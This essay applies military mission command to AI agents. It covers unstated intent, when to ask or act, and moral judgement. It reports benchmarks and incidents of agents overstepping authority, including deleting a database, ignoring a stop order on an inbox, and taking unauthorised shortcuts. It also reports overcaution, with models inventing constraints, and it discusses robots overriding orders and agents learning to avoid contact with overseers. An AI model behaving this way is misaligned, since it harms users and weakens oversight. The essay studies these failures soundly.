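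Informed preferences, meaning what the commander would want if fully informed, are more troublesome. An agent that discovers the poison should obviously not send the company through the ford. But an agent that acts on informed preferences might also call off the crossing because it has a better theory of the campaign.

English contract law has a useful rule of thumb for unstated terms. In 1939 Lord Justice MacKinnon imagined an officious bystander who interrupts the bargaining to suggest an extra term. If both sides would have replied testily, "Oh, of course!", a court may treat the term as part of the contract. A term does not qualify just because it would have made a better bargain. The commander would say "of course" to sparing the family and to keeping soldiers out of poisoned water. A new theory of the campaign would need discussion, so the agent should suggest it to the commander and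 carry on with its task.

### Learning the goal from the person

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed a formal model of an agent that does not know its goal and has to learn it from someone. They called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and many researchers now call it the assistance game. The inverse kind of reinforcement learning works backwards, from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. In the assistance game, the agent then helps the person to obtain that reward. The set-up has four parts:

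1. A person and an agent act in the same world, and each combination of their actions has known probabilities of leading to various results.
2. A reward function scores what happens. The score depends on a quantity θ (theta), which stands for what the person cares about.
3. The person knows θ. The agent has only a probability for each value that θ might take.
4. Both receive the same reward, and both try to make its expected total as large as possible, counting later rewards for somewhat less.

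The commander and the agent share the reward, so the commander gains by showing the agent what matters, and the agent gains by paying attention. An agent still unsure of θ also has a reason to avoid steps it could not undo.

Suppose an agent has watched the commander plan three earlier operations, each time choosing a slow route around a village instead of a fast road through it. The agent starts with two equally likely values of θ, one in which the commander wants to spare villages and one in which the commander cares only about speed. It assumes the commander picks the route that suits the goal nine times in ten. After three slow routes, the odds that the commander wants to spare villages are 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1.

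But perhaps the staff's planning software always offered the slow route first, and a tired commander accepted the first offer nine times in ten whatever the goal. In that case the three choices are no evidence of the commander's goal, and the odds should still be even. Because the agent has a wrong model of the commander, watching more operations will make it more confident that the commander wants to spare villages. If the commander now orders it to take the fast road, and it treats the order like any other choice, it will divide its odds by nine. That leaves 81 to 1 in favour of sparing villages, so it will conclude that the order was a slip.

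This is the model's main weakness, and more data cannot fix it. As Gabriel explains, many different reward functions fit any given behaviour, and choosing among them may be impossible without controversial assumptions about how rational people are. People also seldom face emergencies, so their behaviour reveals little about what they would want in one. Designers can reduce the danger by making the agent uncertain about its model of the person as well as about the goal, and by having it give direct orders far more weight than habits. A language model also has some advantage, because its training text includes a great deal about how tired people use software. But today's agents do not usually work by solving assistance games, so we have to find out by experiment how they handle what people leave out of their instructions.

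### Tests with something missing

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 requests to be carried out on simulated iPhones. Each request had requirements that the user would expect the agent to meet but had not stated. In one, the user wants to listen to a podcast with a colleague by sharing the colleague's wireless earbuds, one each. A good agent notices that stereo would split the sound between them and switches to mono. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 per cent of the scenarios. Agents often failed because they acted without first inspecting the phone. The models would probably do better in ordinary use, because the researchers discarded scenarios that every model passed, and the agents could not ask questions.

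*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of different kinds of omission. It used 48 computer tasks, each with one complete version and six incomplete ones. Five models were each run in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's tools and context, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Kept within the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
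| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Background information | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear limits (the limits were vague) | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any mention of the limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents usually failed to finish the task when they weren't told the goal. Leaving out the limits didn't make them finish less often, but they nearly always broke those limits. A commander would notice an unfinished task at once, but might count a finished one as a success even though the agent had broken the limits.

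The zero in the last row reflects less badly on the agents than it seems to, because the graders held them to limits that the instructions had left out. If nobody could infer a limit, an agent could respect it only by luck. The row for vague limits is probably fairer, since those agents had some warning. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) uses the term "collateral damage" for changes that an agent makes during a harmless request without the user's authorisation. To count these changes, a benchmark's designers have to specify exactly what the user authorised, which real users never do.

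Agents also seem to take little account of how much harm a mistake would do. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of model and harness on 69 kinds of maintenance job, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, using 2,208 different wordings in total. When the instruction named its target exactly, agents that acted did the right thing and nothing more 67.9 per cent of the time. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6 per cent. Across all runs, including those in which the agent did nothing, agents overstepped 27 to 46 per cent of the time, depending on the combination.

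The agents acted in 64.0 per cent of runs when a mistake would spread through shared systems and in 65.5 per cent when it would stay contained. An agent that had learned a standing limit against needless damage would have held back more often when the damage could spread. Four of the five combinations tested used small models, so stronger models may do better.

### Failing to infer and failing to act

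An agent that shells the toll house may not have realised that the commander would mind, or it may have realised and shelled it anyway because that was the quickest way to finish. Better information would help in the first case but not in the second.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell these failures apart. The researchers gave three models ordinary errands in 550 simulated everyday scenes. The models could complete each errand politely or rudely, for example by joining a queue or walking past it. Each model attempted every scene with no hint, with a broad hint such as "traffic rules", and with the exact rule. A separate classifier then sorted the failures.

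| Hint | Followed the norm | Failed to infer the norm | Sacrificed the norm or the errand to the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 47.3% | 6.8% |
| Broad | 43.9% | 32.8% | 18.0% |
| Exact rule | 63.8% | 12.5% | 21.9% |

Without a hint, the models completed 67.4 per cent of the errands, so they were mostly capable of the work. The larger problem was that they failed to infer the norms, and hints greatly reduced this. As the hints improved, the models more often traded off the norm against the errand, partly because an agent has to notice a norm before it can weigh it.

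The models failed mainly because they did not identify which facts in a scene mattered, rather than because they lacked the rules. When Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro five general norms retrieved from a large collection, it followed the relevant norm in 24.5 per cent of scenes, compared with 21.6 per cent without help. When they instead described the relevant facts in the scene and mentioned no rule, the figure rose to 67.1 per cent, but people had already selected those facts for the model. This is a practical form of what philosophers call the frame problem. The model had information about queues but did not treat the queue in the scene as relevant. A staff officer may therefore help more by adding "there is a family in the toll house" to an order than by attaching the law of war.

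Some agents fail to act on what they know. In *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), GPT-5 judged correctly about 90 per cent of the time whether sharing information would be proper. When it had to carry out the task itself, it leaked an image in 56.9 per cent of the cases where sharing was improper. It may not have checked whether sharing was proper before acting. When another model, Mistral Large 3, was prompted to check the relevant privacy norms first, its image leaks fell from 82.1 to 29.6 per cent, and it still shared images in 92.0 per cent of the cases where it should. Telling the same model to reason before acting cut leaks to 8.6 per cent, but it then shared only 13.4 per cent of the images it should have shared.

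Agents can also overreact to what they have correctly understood. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks while hidden problems, such as a congested port, came and went. The models identified between 84 and 88 per cent of the problems, but two of them did worse overall than a simple rule that ignored every warning sign, apparently because they spent more on protection than it was worth. These were hidden facts rather than hidden goals, but an agent at the bridge could make the same mistake if it correctly inferred that the commander wants to avoid casualties and then waited all night for engineers.

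Reasoning before acting can close much of the gap. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared how often models recognised that they needed a tool with how often they used it. The standard version of one Qwen3 model recognised the need 42.6 percentage points more often than it acted on it, while in the reasoning version the difference was 2.0 points. But deciding to use a calculator is much easier than balancing lives against a deadline, and the Mistral result shows that more reasoning can make an agent too cautious to be useful.

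### Whether the agent substitutes its own goals

Some commanders will prefer an agent that never guesses. They may argue that an agent has to draw any unstated goal from its training, so it will pursue its own habits or its developer's preferences and describe them as the commander's intent. The Prussian generals who presented their own plans as obedience did much the same.

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this worry. It tested ten models on 100 pairs of practical questions that differed by a single fact, such as whether someone had to move a couch or a lamp. An unstated constraint applied in only one version of each pair. All ten models sometimes followed the constraint when it did not apply, in between 12 and 39 per cent of trials. Human raters did so about 10 per cent of the time, but the researchers had used the same ratings to choose the questions,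 which biases the comparison in the humans' favour. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, but it also observed 18 per cent of those that did not, so some of the models' apparent understanding was general caution.

However, an agent can't really avoid guessing what its commander wants. If it storms the bridge, it assumes that the commander would accept the casualties, and if it waits, it assumes that the commander can spare the night. Even stopping to ask uses up time that somebody may need. It is useful to distinguish an agent that guesses wrongly about the commander's goals from one that pursues its own, because the two behave differently when the facts change. If the commander reports that the family has left the toll house and the agent still refuses to shell it, without giving any other reason, it was probably acting on a limit of its own rather than a guess about the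 commander's goals. Li and colleagues' pairs work on the same principle, and an army could write similar pairs.

The officious bystander test is useful here too, because it limits the agent to goals that the commander would accept without discussion. The agent will sometimes do too little as a result, and a commander may later wish that it had acted on a less obvious guess. That seems acceptable while agents still invent constraints as often as they do.

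The agent could also tell the commander what it has assumed, but it cannot list every assumption, for the same reason that the commander could not list every goal. It needs to find the few that matter. Pu, Lee and Sehwag (2026), in *LHAW*, removed goals, constraints and other information from tasks, then ran agents on the incomplete versions to see which omissions changed the outcome. A staff could similarly run an agent on a draft order twenty times in simulation. If the agent shells the toll house in half the runs and goes round it in the other half, the order needs a sentence about the toll house. This will not reveal assumptions that the agent makes in every run, and there are likely to be many of these because every run uses the same model.

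## Initiative: when to act, when to ask and when to depart from orders

However carefully a staff tests an order, an agent in the field will eventually meet a situation that the order does not fit. It can then follow the order, ask the commander, or do something else on its own authority.

A captain who storms the mined bridge because the order says to seize it is obeying the letter of the order. A captain who takes the company to the ford so that the brigade can cross, and reports this as soon as possible, is showing disciplined initiative. A captain who attacks a weakly held village nearby because it looks like a good opportunity is freelancing. Nobody has forbidden the attack, but it serves the captain's plan and not the commander's. If the commander hears about the mines and the ford and still orders the assault, a captain who uses the ford anyway is insubordinate, unless there are grounds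 for refusing the commander's purpose itself.

Real cases are harder to sort. At Copenhagen in April 1801, Horatio Nelson was attacking a line of Danish ships and batteries while his superior, Sir Hyde Parker, watched from several miles away. Three of Nelson's ships had run aground, and Parker signalled him to break off. Nelson kept his own signal for close action flying and, the story goes, put his telescope to his blind eye so that he could say he had not seen Parker's. He knew that a retreat would take damaged ships through a narrow channel under fire. Most of the Danish line soon fell silent. The frigates did obey Parker, and a shot killed their commander, Edward Riou, as they turned away. (Some accounts hold that Parker meant the signal only as permission to withdraw, in which case Nelson disobeyed nothing.)

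At Gettysburg in July 1863, George Meade told Daniel Sickles to hold the southern end of a ridge with his corps. Sickles thought the ground too low and preferred a rise well in front of it. He asked permission to move there, and Meade's artillery chief came to look but would not authorise it. Sickles moved about 10,000 men forward anyway. This left both ends of his line exposed and a vital hill undefended, and he lost around 4,000 men that afternoon.

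Both men thought they were serving their superior's purpose. But Meade's headquarters was a short ride away, and the neighbouring corps counted on Sickles to be where Meade had put him. Nelson could not have argued his case to Parker by signal flag in the middle of a battle. These facts matter more than the results in judging their decisions. If the Danish guns had held out a few hours longer, Nelson's decision would have looked much worse, but it would have been just as reasonable.

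### A rule for asking and acting

Whether to ask depends on how sure the subordinate is, what a mistake would cost and how much trouble it is to ask. Let *p* be the probability that an agent has read the commander's intent rightly. If it acts, it gains *G* when it is right and loses *L* when it is wrong. Asking costs *c*, which covers the delay, the commander's attention and the chance that the enemy detects the radio. To keep things simple, assume that the commander always answers correctly, and that an agent whose reading was wrong then stops and neither gains nor loses anything. On average, the options are worth:

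- acting: *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*
- asking: *pG* − *c*
- doing nothing: 0

Both of the first two lines include *pG*, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The agent should ask when (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*.

If *L* is 100 and *c* is 5, an agent should ask when it is less than 95 per cent sure and act when it is more sure than that. At 90 per cent it expects to lose 10 by acting without asking, and at 97 per cent it expects to lose only 3.

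When the agent cannot reach anyone, it has to compare acting with doing nothing, and it should act only when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. If *G* is 20, it needs to be at least 83 per cent sure. An agent that is 90 per cent sure should therefore act if the radio is down, but ask first if it is working. Under military doctrine, a captain should do much the same. The rule also makes Sickles's move hard to justify. He could easily have asked and stood to lose a great deal, so he needed to be almost certain before moving without permission.

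Some of the simplifying assumptions matter more than others. If the commander's answer still lets a mistaken agent achieve the gain, the agent should ask when (1 − *p*)(*L* + *G*) is greater than *c*, which only moves the switch from 95 to about 96 per cent. But doing nothing often does harm. If a wounded soldier will probably die while the agent waits, even poor odds of success can justify acting. The value of *c* also depends on how many other agents are asking. A commander with fifty agents that each ask ten questions an hour must answer 500 an hour, and most of the agents will wait so long that they might as well have lost the link.

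### When the agent is surer than it should be

The agent has to estimate *p* itself, and the rule fails if the estimate is too high. An agent might claim to be 97 per cent sure when it is right in only 80 per cent of such cases. It would act without asking because it expects to lose 3 by acting and 5 by asking, but its average loss from acting would be 20.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents to estimate their chances of completing tasks. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a success rate of 77 per cent. Completing a task is different from reading someone's intent, but an equally large error about intent would do serious harm. With *G* at 50, *L* at 100 and nobody to ask, an agent should act if it is more than 67 per cent sure. An agent that was 77 per cent sure would act, expecting to gain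 15.5, but if its true chance of being right were 22 per cent, it would lose 67 on average.

The rule also makes overconfidence worse in practice, because it lets the agent act alone only when it is most confident, and those cases will include many of its worst overestimates. A commander can guard against this by replacing the agent's stated confidence with how often it was right the last few hundred times it stated the same confidence. Kaddour and colleagues got the most accurate estimates when they told agents to look for bugs in the work. Agents also tended to tell successes from failures better before starting than when reviewing the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. So it may be more useful to ask an agent beforehand what could be wrong with its reading of an order than to ask afterwards how sure it is.

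Officers misjudge their chances as well. Burton Brender, an American armour officer, gives the example of George Custer at the Little Bighorn in 1876 in an article republished by the defence magazine Salute. Custer had orders to drive Sitting Bull's coalition towards the rest of the brigade. He believed that enemy scouts had seen him and that the enemy would escape if he waited, so he attacked what he took to be a weak-willed opponent. He met thousands of determined fighters, who killed nearly everyone with him. Custer probably understood the purpose of the operation, but he misjudged the enemy. An agent's *p* therefore has to cover the situation as well as the commander's wishes.

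### Whether agents ask

Language models have long tended to answer ambiguous questions without asking for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a thousand factual questions. More than half were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When the researchers simply posed the questions, no model asked for clarification more than about 5 per cent of the time.

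By the rule above, that may not be much of a fault. A wrong guess about a film wastes only a few seconds of the user's time, so answering straight away can be sensible. Guessing in the middle of real work is more worrying. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites earlier research in which agents tended to make up missing details that their tools needed instead of asking for them.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this with 300 programming and database tasks. They removed, made vague or contradicted three to five necessary pieces of information in each task, so that the agent would find most of the gaps only after starting. It could ask a simulated person questions, but that person answered only those about the gaps. These are the results for the database tasks, where a model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

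| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that concerned a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model passed more than 9.4 per cent when it had to ask.

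The drop in pass rates exaggerates the problem, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent had a 61 per cent chance of noticing each of four gaps, independently of the others, it would notice all four in only 14 per cent of attempts. The last two columns are more informative. GPT-5.3-Codex missed most of the gaps, and nearly half of even Claude Opus 4.6's questions were about things that were not gaps. Newer models have since replaced all four. Trinh and colleagues also found that training can help. A smaller model rewarded for asking about the gaps and avoiding unnecessary questions asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

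Agents in everyday use stop to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about half a million sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), and in 11 per cent of stops it sought approval before acting.

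New users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. With experience, users seem to have moved from approving everything to stepping in when something looked wrong, as a commander might with a lieutenant who had settled in.

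These figures show that the agent asks more when the work is harder, as the rule requires. Anthropic acknowledges that they do not show whether it asks at the right moments. Claude itself also classified the sessions and the reasons for stopping.

### Whether to correct the commander's orders

Nelson departed from an order because he could see things that Parker could not. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines another reason to depart from orders: people sometimes give the wrong one by mistake. In its model, a version of the assistance game, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions in each round, and the robot decides whether to comply. The person usually orders a good action but sometimes a poor one, and the worse an action is, the less likely the person is to order it. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person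 cares about, then takes whichever action is best according to that estimate.

Milli and colleagues define the *autonomy advantage* as the average extra reward that the robot gets compared with simply obeying. They prove that if the robot's model of the person is right, the best possible robot does at least as well on average as one that simply obeys, and that it obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. As it learns more, it comes to follow orders only when they are the best available. Its advantage is eventually largest with the people who make the most mistakes, although it learns more slowly from them because their orders reveal less.

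For example, a commander who has always sent supply trucks by covered roads might, at three in the morning, order one across an open field. A robot that has learned from the earlier orders would take the covered road instead, and the commander would probably be grateful.

Now suppose there is a hospital on the covered road and the commander has promised to keep military traffic away from it. The robot's model includes only speed and cover, so the order to cross the field still looks like a slip. The robot will overrule this sensible order each time it is given.

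In simulations, robots whose models lacked something the person cared about obeyed too little, and they could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. Robots whose models included them were more obedient and still did better than the blindly obedient robots. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that include too much rather than too little, and erring on the side of obedience for now.

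They also found a way for some robots to detect that their model is missing something. A robot that infers the preferences that best explain its orders should nearly always agree with the first order, because a single order gives it no evidence of a mistake. So the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have agreed with each one if it were the only order. If it would have overruled several, its model probably leaves something out, and it should go on obeying. In the simulations, this helped the robots with missing features and did not hurt the others.

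These theorems are of limited use to an army for two reasons. They cover only the reward from each separate decision, but other units plan on the truck being where the commander sent it. The robot in the model also cannot ask questions. A real one could send the message "Did you mean the covered road?", which would do very little harm compared with driving past the hospital. Correcting apparent slips without asking therefore makes sense only when the link is down or there is no time.

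### The vehicle that took the detour

Hepworth and colleagues describe such a case in their fictional evacuation story. Aircraft cannot reach an unconscious soldier, so the commander sends the soldier to a field hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly under trees. The vehicle's orders are to put concealment before speed, and to notify the commander with a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time.

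The vehicle first slows down because it is raising too much dust. Slowing down adds 2 or 3 per cent, and the commander agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round that keeps the vehicle hidden adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, finds that the message has not got through, and takes the detour at once. The commander receives the report when the vehicle is partway round and approves, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

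Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as mission command working just as it would between people. But their definition of disciplined initiative requires a subordinate to stay within the parameters of the commander's intent, and they describe the detour as going beyond the allowable limit. This leaves unclear whether the vehicle showed initiative or broke an order.

The wording of the order suggests that it did neither. The order required the vehicle to notify the commander with a recommendation, which it tried to do, but did not require it to wait for permission. Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5 per cent as a limit on the vehicle's authority only afterwards. A real order with the same ambiguity could cause trouble, because one agent might read it as a duty to report and another as a reason to stop and wait.

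Even if the 5 per cent was a limit, the detour looks like sound initiative. The commander wanted to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. Stopping at the fallen tree would have kept the vehicle on its route but used up the time that the limit was meant to protect. The vehicle had tried to ask, and waiting for an answer risked serious harm.

The commander's approval adds little to this argument. The commander gave it when the vehicle was already on the detour and the casualty was stable, so refusing would have achieved nothing. If commanders approve departures that turn out well and condemn those that turn out badly, subordinates learn to take risks when they expect to be lucky. The vehicle's decision was reasonable given the information it had at the fallen tree, and it would have been just as reasonable if the soldier had died on the way.

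In the story, the vehicle can relax some of its constraints when it loses the link, which creates a further risk. An agent trained on many such missions might score better when it was out of contact, and training could then teach it to prefer routes with poor reception. An army could check for this by comparing how often different vehicles lose the link on the same roads. It could also specify in the order what the vehicle may do when it cannot reach anyone, for example by allowing a detour of up to 10 per cent.

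### When initiative and error look the same

The story is easy to judge because Hepworth and colleagues tell us why the vehicle turned off the track. A commander usually sees only what an agent did. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), a wider review of testing methods, describes this problem under the heading "Initiative or insubordination". A system reorders priorities at several levels of command as the situation changes. It may be responding to new intelligence, as the commander wants, or it may have misread the commander's intent. The new priorities can be the same in both cases. Each change also gives new tasks to units lower down, so the uncertainty spreads, and the commander no longer knows which assumptions the priorities depend on.

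For example, an agent might move the brigade's bridging equipment from the ford to a crossing further south. It may have received reports of enemy tanks near the ford, or it may have interpreted "cross tonight" as "cross by the shortest route".

The staff might be able to tell which it was from several decisions, but not from one. They can apply Ward and colleagues' test for intentions by rerunning the decision from the agent's records without the reports of tanks, to see whether the agent still sends the equipment south. But the answer would often come too late to help that night. It would be quicker to have the agent name the new fact behind every change of priority, so that the staff can check whether the fact is true and whether it arrived before the decision. An agent could still name a true fact that had nothing to do with its decision, but the check would catch changes that followed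 no new information.

A test pilot for collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to accompany crewed fighters, argues in War on the Rocks that operators should be more open to surprises. An agent may find a good solution that nobody expected. If a patrol area loses one corner, for instance, the agent may stop following the boundary and cut across to cover more ground. Air crews normally treat unexpected behaviour as a fault, and older uncrewed aircraft follow a fixed list of approved actions when they lose contact. The pilot wants the Air Force to write a manual that teaches operators to "expect surprises and judge them on their merits". It would rate risks by how hard a task is for the agent, which may differ from how hard it is for a person, and would account for how much attention the operator can spare.

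This is sensible for the patrol route, where the operator has time to think and can reverse the decision. It is less practical when a mistake could kill someone within seconds. In the first live flight of the control software on one of these aircraft, the agent only had to hold its height and speed within a marked area. It made an inappropriate turn, and the pilot immediately put it on a planned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. Nobody could have weighed the merits of the turn first. The operator faces the same kind of choice as the agent, because letting a bad idea continue may do far more harm than stopping a good one. So the operator should often stop the agent first and work out afterwards whether it was right. If it was, the next crew can let it do the same thing.

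### Agents that exceed their task

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things their users have not authorised. They developed 286 tasks from 44 real cases. In one, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and allows it to consult an online forum. The agent posts a reply there under the user's name that includes sensitive code. Four recent models, each tested at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, overstepped in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the tasks come from situations in which agents are known to have gone wrong.

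Thinking longer made little difference to how often the agents overstepped, with a rate of 19.3 per cent at low effort and 19.1 per cent at high effort. The agents also took little account of the harm a mistake would do. They overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when this would do direct harm and in 20.8 per cent when it would not, a difference that was not statistically significant. An agent following the ask-or-act rule would have held back far more often when *L* was large.

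Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the rest. The simulated user refused any improper action an agent proposed, so asking may well have directly caused some of this difference. But the agents chose when to ask, and they may have asked mostly when the limits of the task were already clear to them.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, found that more capable models exceeded their authority more often. Each of their 648 tasks offered a permitted but laborious method and a tempting shortcut that the agent had no authority to take. Models that completed more than 90 per cent of the tasks took a shortcut in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. The shortcuts were seldom necessary, since 86 per cent of the tasks were completed without one in at least one run. Like Zhang and colleagues'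 benchmark, this one deliberately tempts the agent, so the rates do not describe everyday use.

Zhang and colleagues found no link between completing tasks and overstepping. The two results are compatible, because most of their models completed about 95 per cent of the tasks, leaving too little variation in ability to reveal a link easily. Cao and colleagues included much weaker models. One of these overstepped in only 3 per cent of runs, but it completed just 27 per cent of the tasks and so had few chances to overstep. Restraint varied a good deal among the capable models. Two Qwen models each completed about 92 per cent of the tasks, but one overstepped in 43 per cent of runs and the other in 61 per cent. An army choosing between capable agents would therefore have to test restraint separately from ability.

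News reports tend to group all such failures together, though they have different causes. In one case from TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. While clearing out an old test folder, the agent followed links back to the originals and deleted 48,218 of them in under two minutes. It seems to have intended to obey and made a technical mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* contrasts an accident of this kind with an incident in April 2026, when a Claude agent deleted a storage volume to get past an obstacle and wiped out a company's database in nine seconds. That agent chose to delete the volume, and it should have asked first, because deleting a database can do enormous damage and asking takes almost no effort.

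A third case looks more like a forgotten order. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), a blog post that quotes her account, reports that she told it to suggest what to delete and "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the agent condensed its working memory. It began deleting messages and continued when she told it from her phone to stop, so she had to run to the computer. When she questioned it afterwards, the agent said it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but it may only have been agreeing with her question.

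No estimate of *p* would have helped there, because an agent that has lost the instruction to wait has no reason to think it needs permission. Yue could have let the agent propose deletions without giving it the power to make them. That would also have stopped it from using its initiative while she was out of reach, but tidying an inbox doesn't require initiative.

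## Judgement in cases that rules do not settle

An agent that follows the rule for when to ask and when to act still has to decide how bad a mistake would be. Losing a platoon on the bridge is worse than arriving late, but the formula does not specify how much worse, so somebody has to decide that for this particular crossing. Judgement is the ability to decide well in a case that no available rule settles.

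Immanuel Kant explained in 1781 why writing more rules would not remove the need for judgement. To use a rule, a person has to see that the case falls under it. If that took a second rule, the person would have to see that the case fell under the second rule too, and so on without end. Suppose an army forbids its captains to storm a bridge that is "prepared for demolition". A captain can see wires, but they may be left over from last year. A further rule could define "prepared" as having charges connected to a firing device, but the captain would then have to decide whether the box on the far bank is a firing device. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. He observed that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still blunder in applying them.

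Kant showed that nobody can apply rules only by consulting other rules, because each of those would need a further rule for applying it. This regress gives people no advantage over machines. A computer escapes it too, because its circuits carry out the lowest-level instructions without consulting another rule. Kant's argument therefore leaves open who or what can apply rules well.

In Aristotle's account, practical wisdom also requires good goals. This distinguishes it from cleverness, the ability to reach whatever goal one has, which a villain may also have. A practically wise person sees what good goals require in particular circumstances. This takes experience, which is why Aristotle thought that the young could excel at geometry but not at practical wisdom. He also thought that when a law fits a case its author did not foresee badly, one should decide as the lawgiver would have if present,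 which is nearly what a commander asks of the captain at the mined bridge.

Judgement is easy to confuse with other abilities that the captain needs at the same moment.

| Ability | Example at the bridge | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Estimating the chance that the defenders will blow up the bridge | Compare many estimates with what happened |
| Calculation | Working out how long the company needs to reach the ford | Check the arithmetic |
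| Expertise | Recognising a demolition charge from its wiring | Have engineers take it apart |
| Judgement | Deciding whether crossing tonight is worth the soldiers it will cost | Ask whether the reasons stand up to other competent people |

Experience produces expertise more reliably than it produces judgement. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about intuition, jointly concluded in 2009 that people can trust an expert's intuition only where events follow regular patterns and the expert has had good opportunities to learn them. A captain has little opportunity to learn from storming a mined bridge, because it may happen only once in a career and the captain will never find out what would have happened at the ford.

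### Whether moral judgement can be written down

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, gave two philosophical arguments against weapons that choose their own targets. The first one starts from the limits of rules:

1. Soldiers who decide whether to kill need moral judgement.
2. No list of rules can capture moral judgement.
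3. A machine can act only on the rules in its program.
4. Therefore no machine can replicate moral judgement, and deploying weapons in the hope that they will is morally problematic.

Many philosophers accept the second premise, including some who believe in general moral principles. John Stuart Mill thought that one principle underlay all morality, yet he wrote that nobody could devise rules of conduct that needed no exceptions. The first premise seems to apply well beyond weapons. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that any machine that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make its own moral judgements.

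The third premise is out of date. It describes programs whose developers wrote down what to do in each kind of case. Nobody writes such rules for a language model. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the model's output fits a vast set of examples, then adjust them further according to how well it performs. The finished model still follows rules in one sense, since a person with enough time could work through its arithmetic by hand. But philosophers who say that moral judgement cannot be codified mean that nobody can state what a wise person knows as a useful set of principles, and the model's numbers are not a set of principles either. The argument works only if "rules" means the same thing in the second and third premises. If it means principles, the third premise is false of language models. If it means any finite procedure, the second premise needs a new defence, because a brain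 may turn out to follow one too.

Kant thought that examples sharpen judgement, though he compared them to a toddler's walking frame. Training a model on examples also has a drawback, because a commander can read a written rule before the mission, but nobody can tell from the model's parameters what it has learned about sparing civilians.

Besides their point about rules, Purves and colleagues think moral judgement may require perceiving facts as morally important, moral imagination, or experiences with a particular feel, and that machines can have none of these. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, add empathy to the capacities that robots will plausibly lack. The claim about perception can be partly tested. In Zhao and colleagues' errands, models often failed to identify which facts mattered, but they identified some without help, so the claim that machines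 can never do this looks too strong. No test of behaviour could settle the claim about felt experience. A commander cannot inspect a captain's feelings either, and we assume that captains have them because they are built as we are.

### Acting for the right reasons

In their second argument, Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might one day decide exactly as a good soldier would, but they argue that it would still act for no reason. To act for a reason, one must have beliefs and desires, or at least treat something as counting in favour of the act, and they deny that a machine can do either. Its killing would therefore be morally deficient in one respect, however well it chose its targets.

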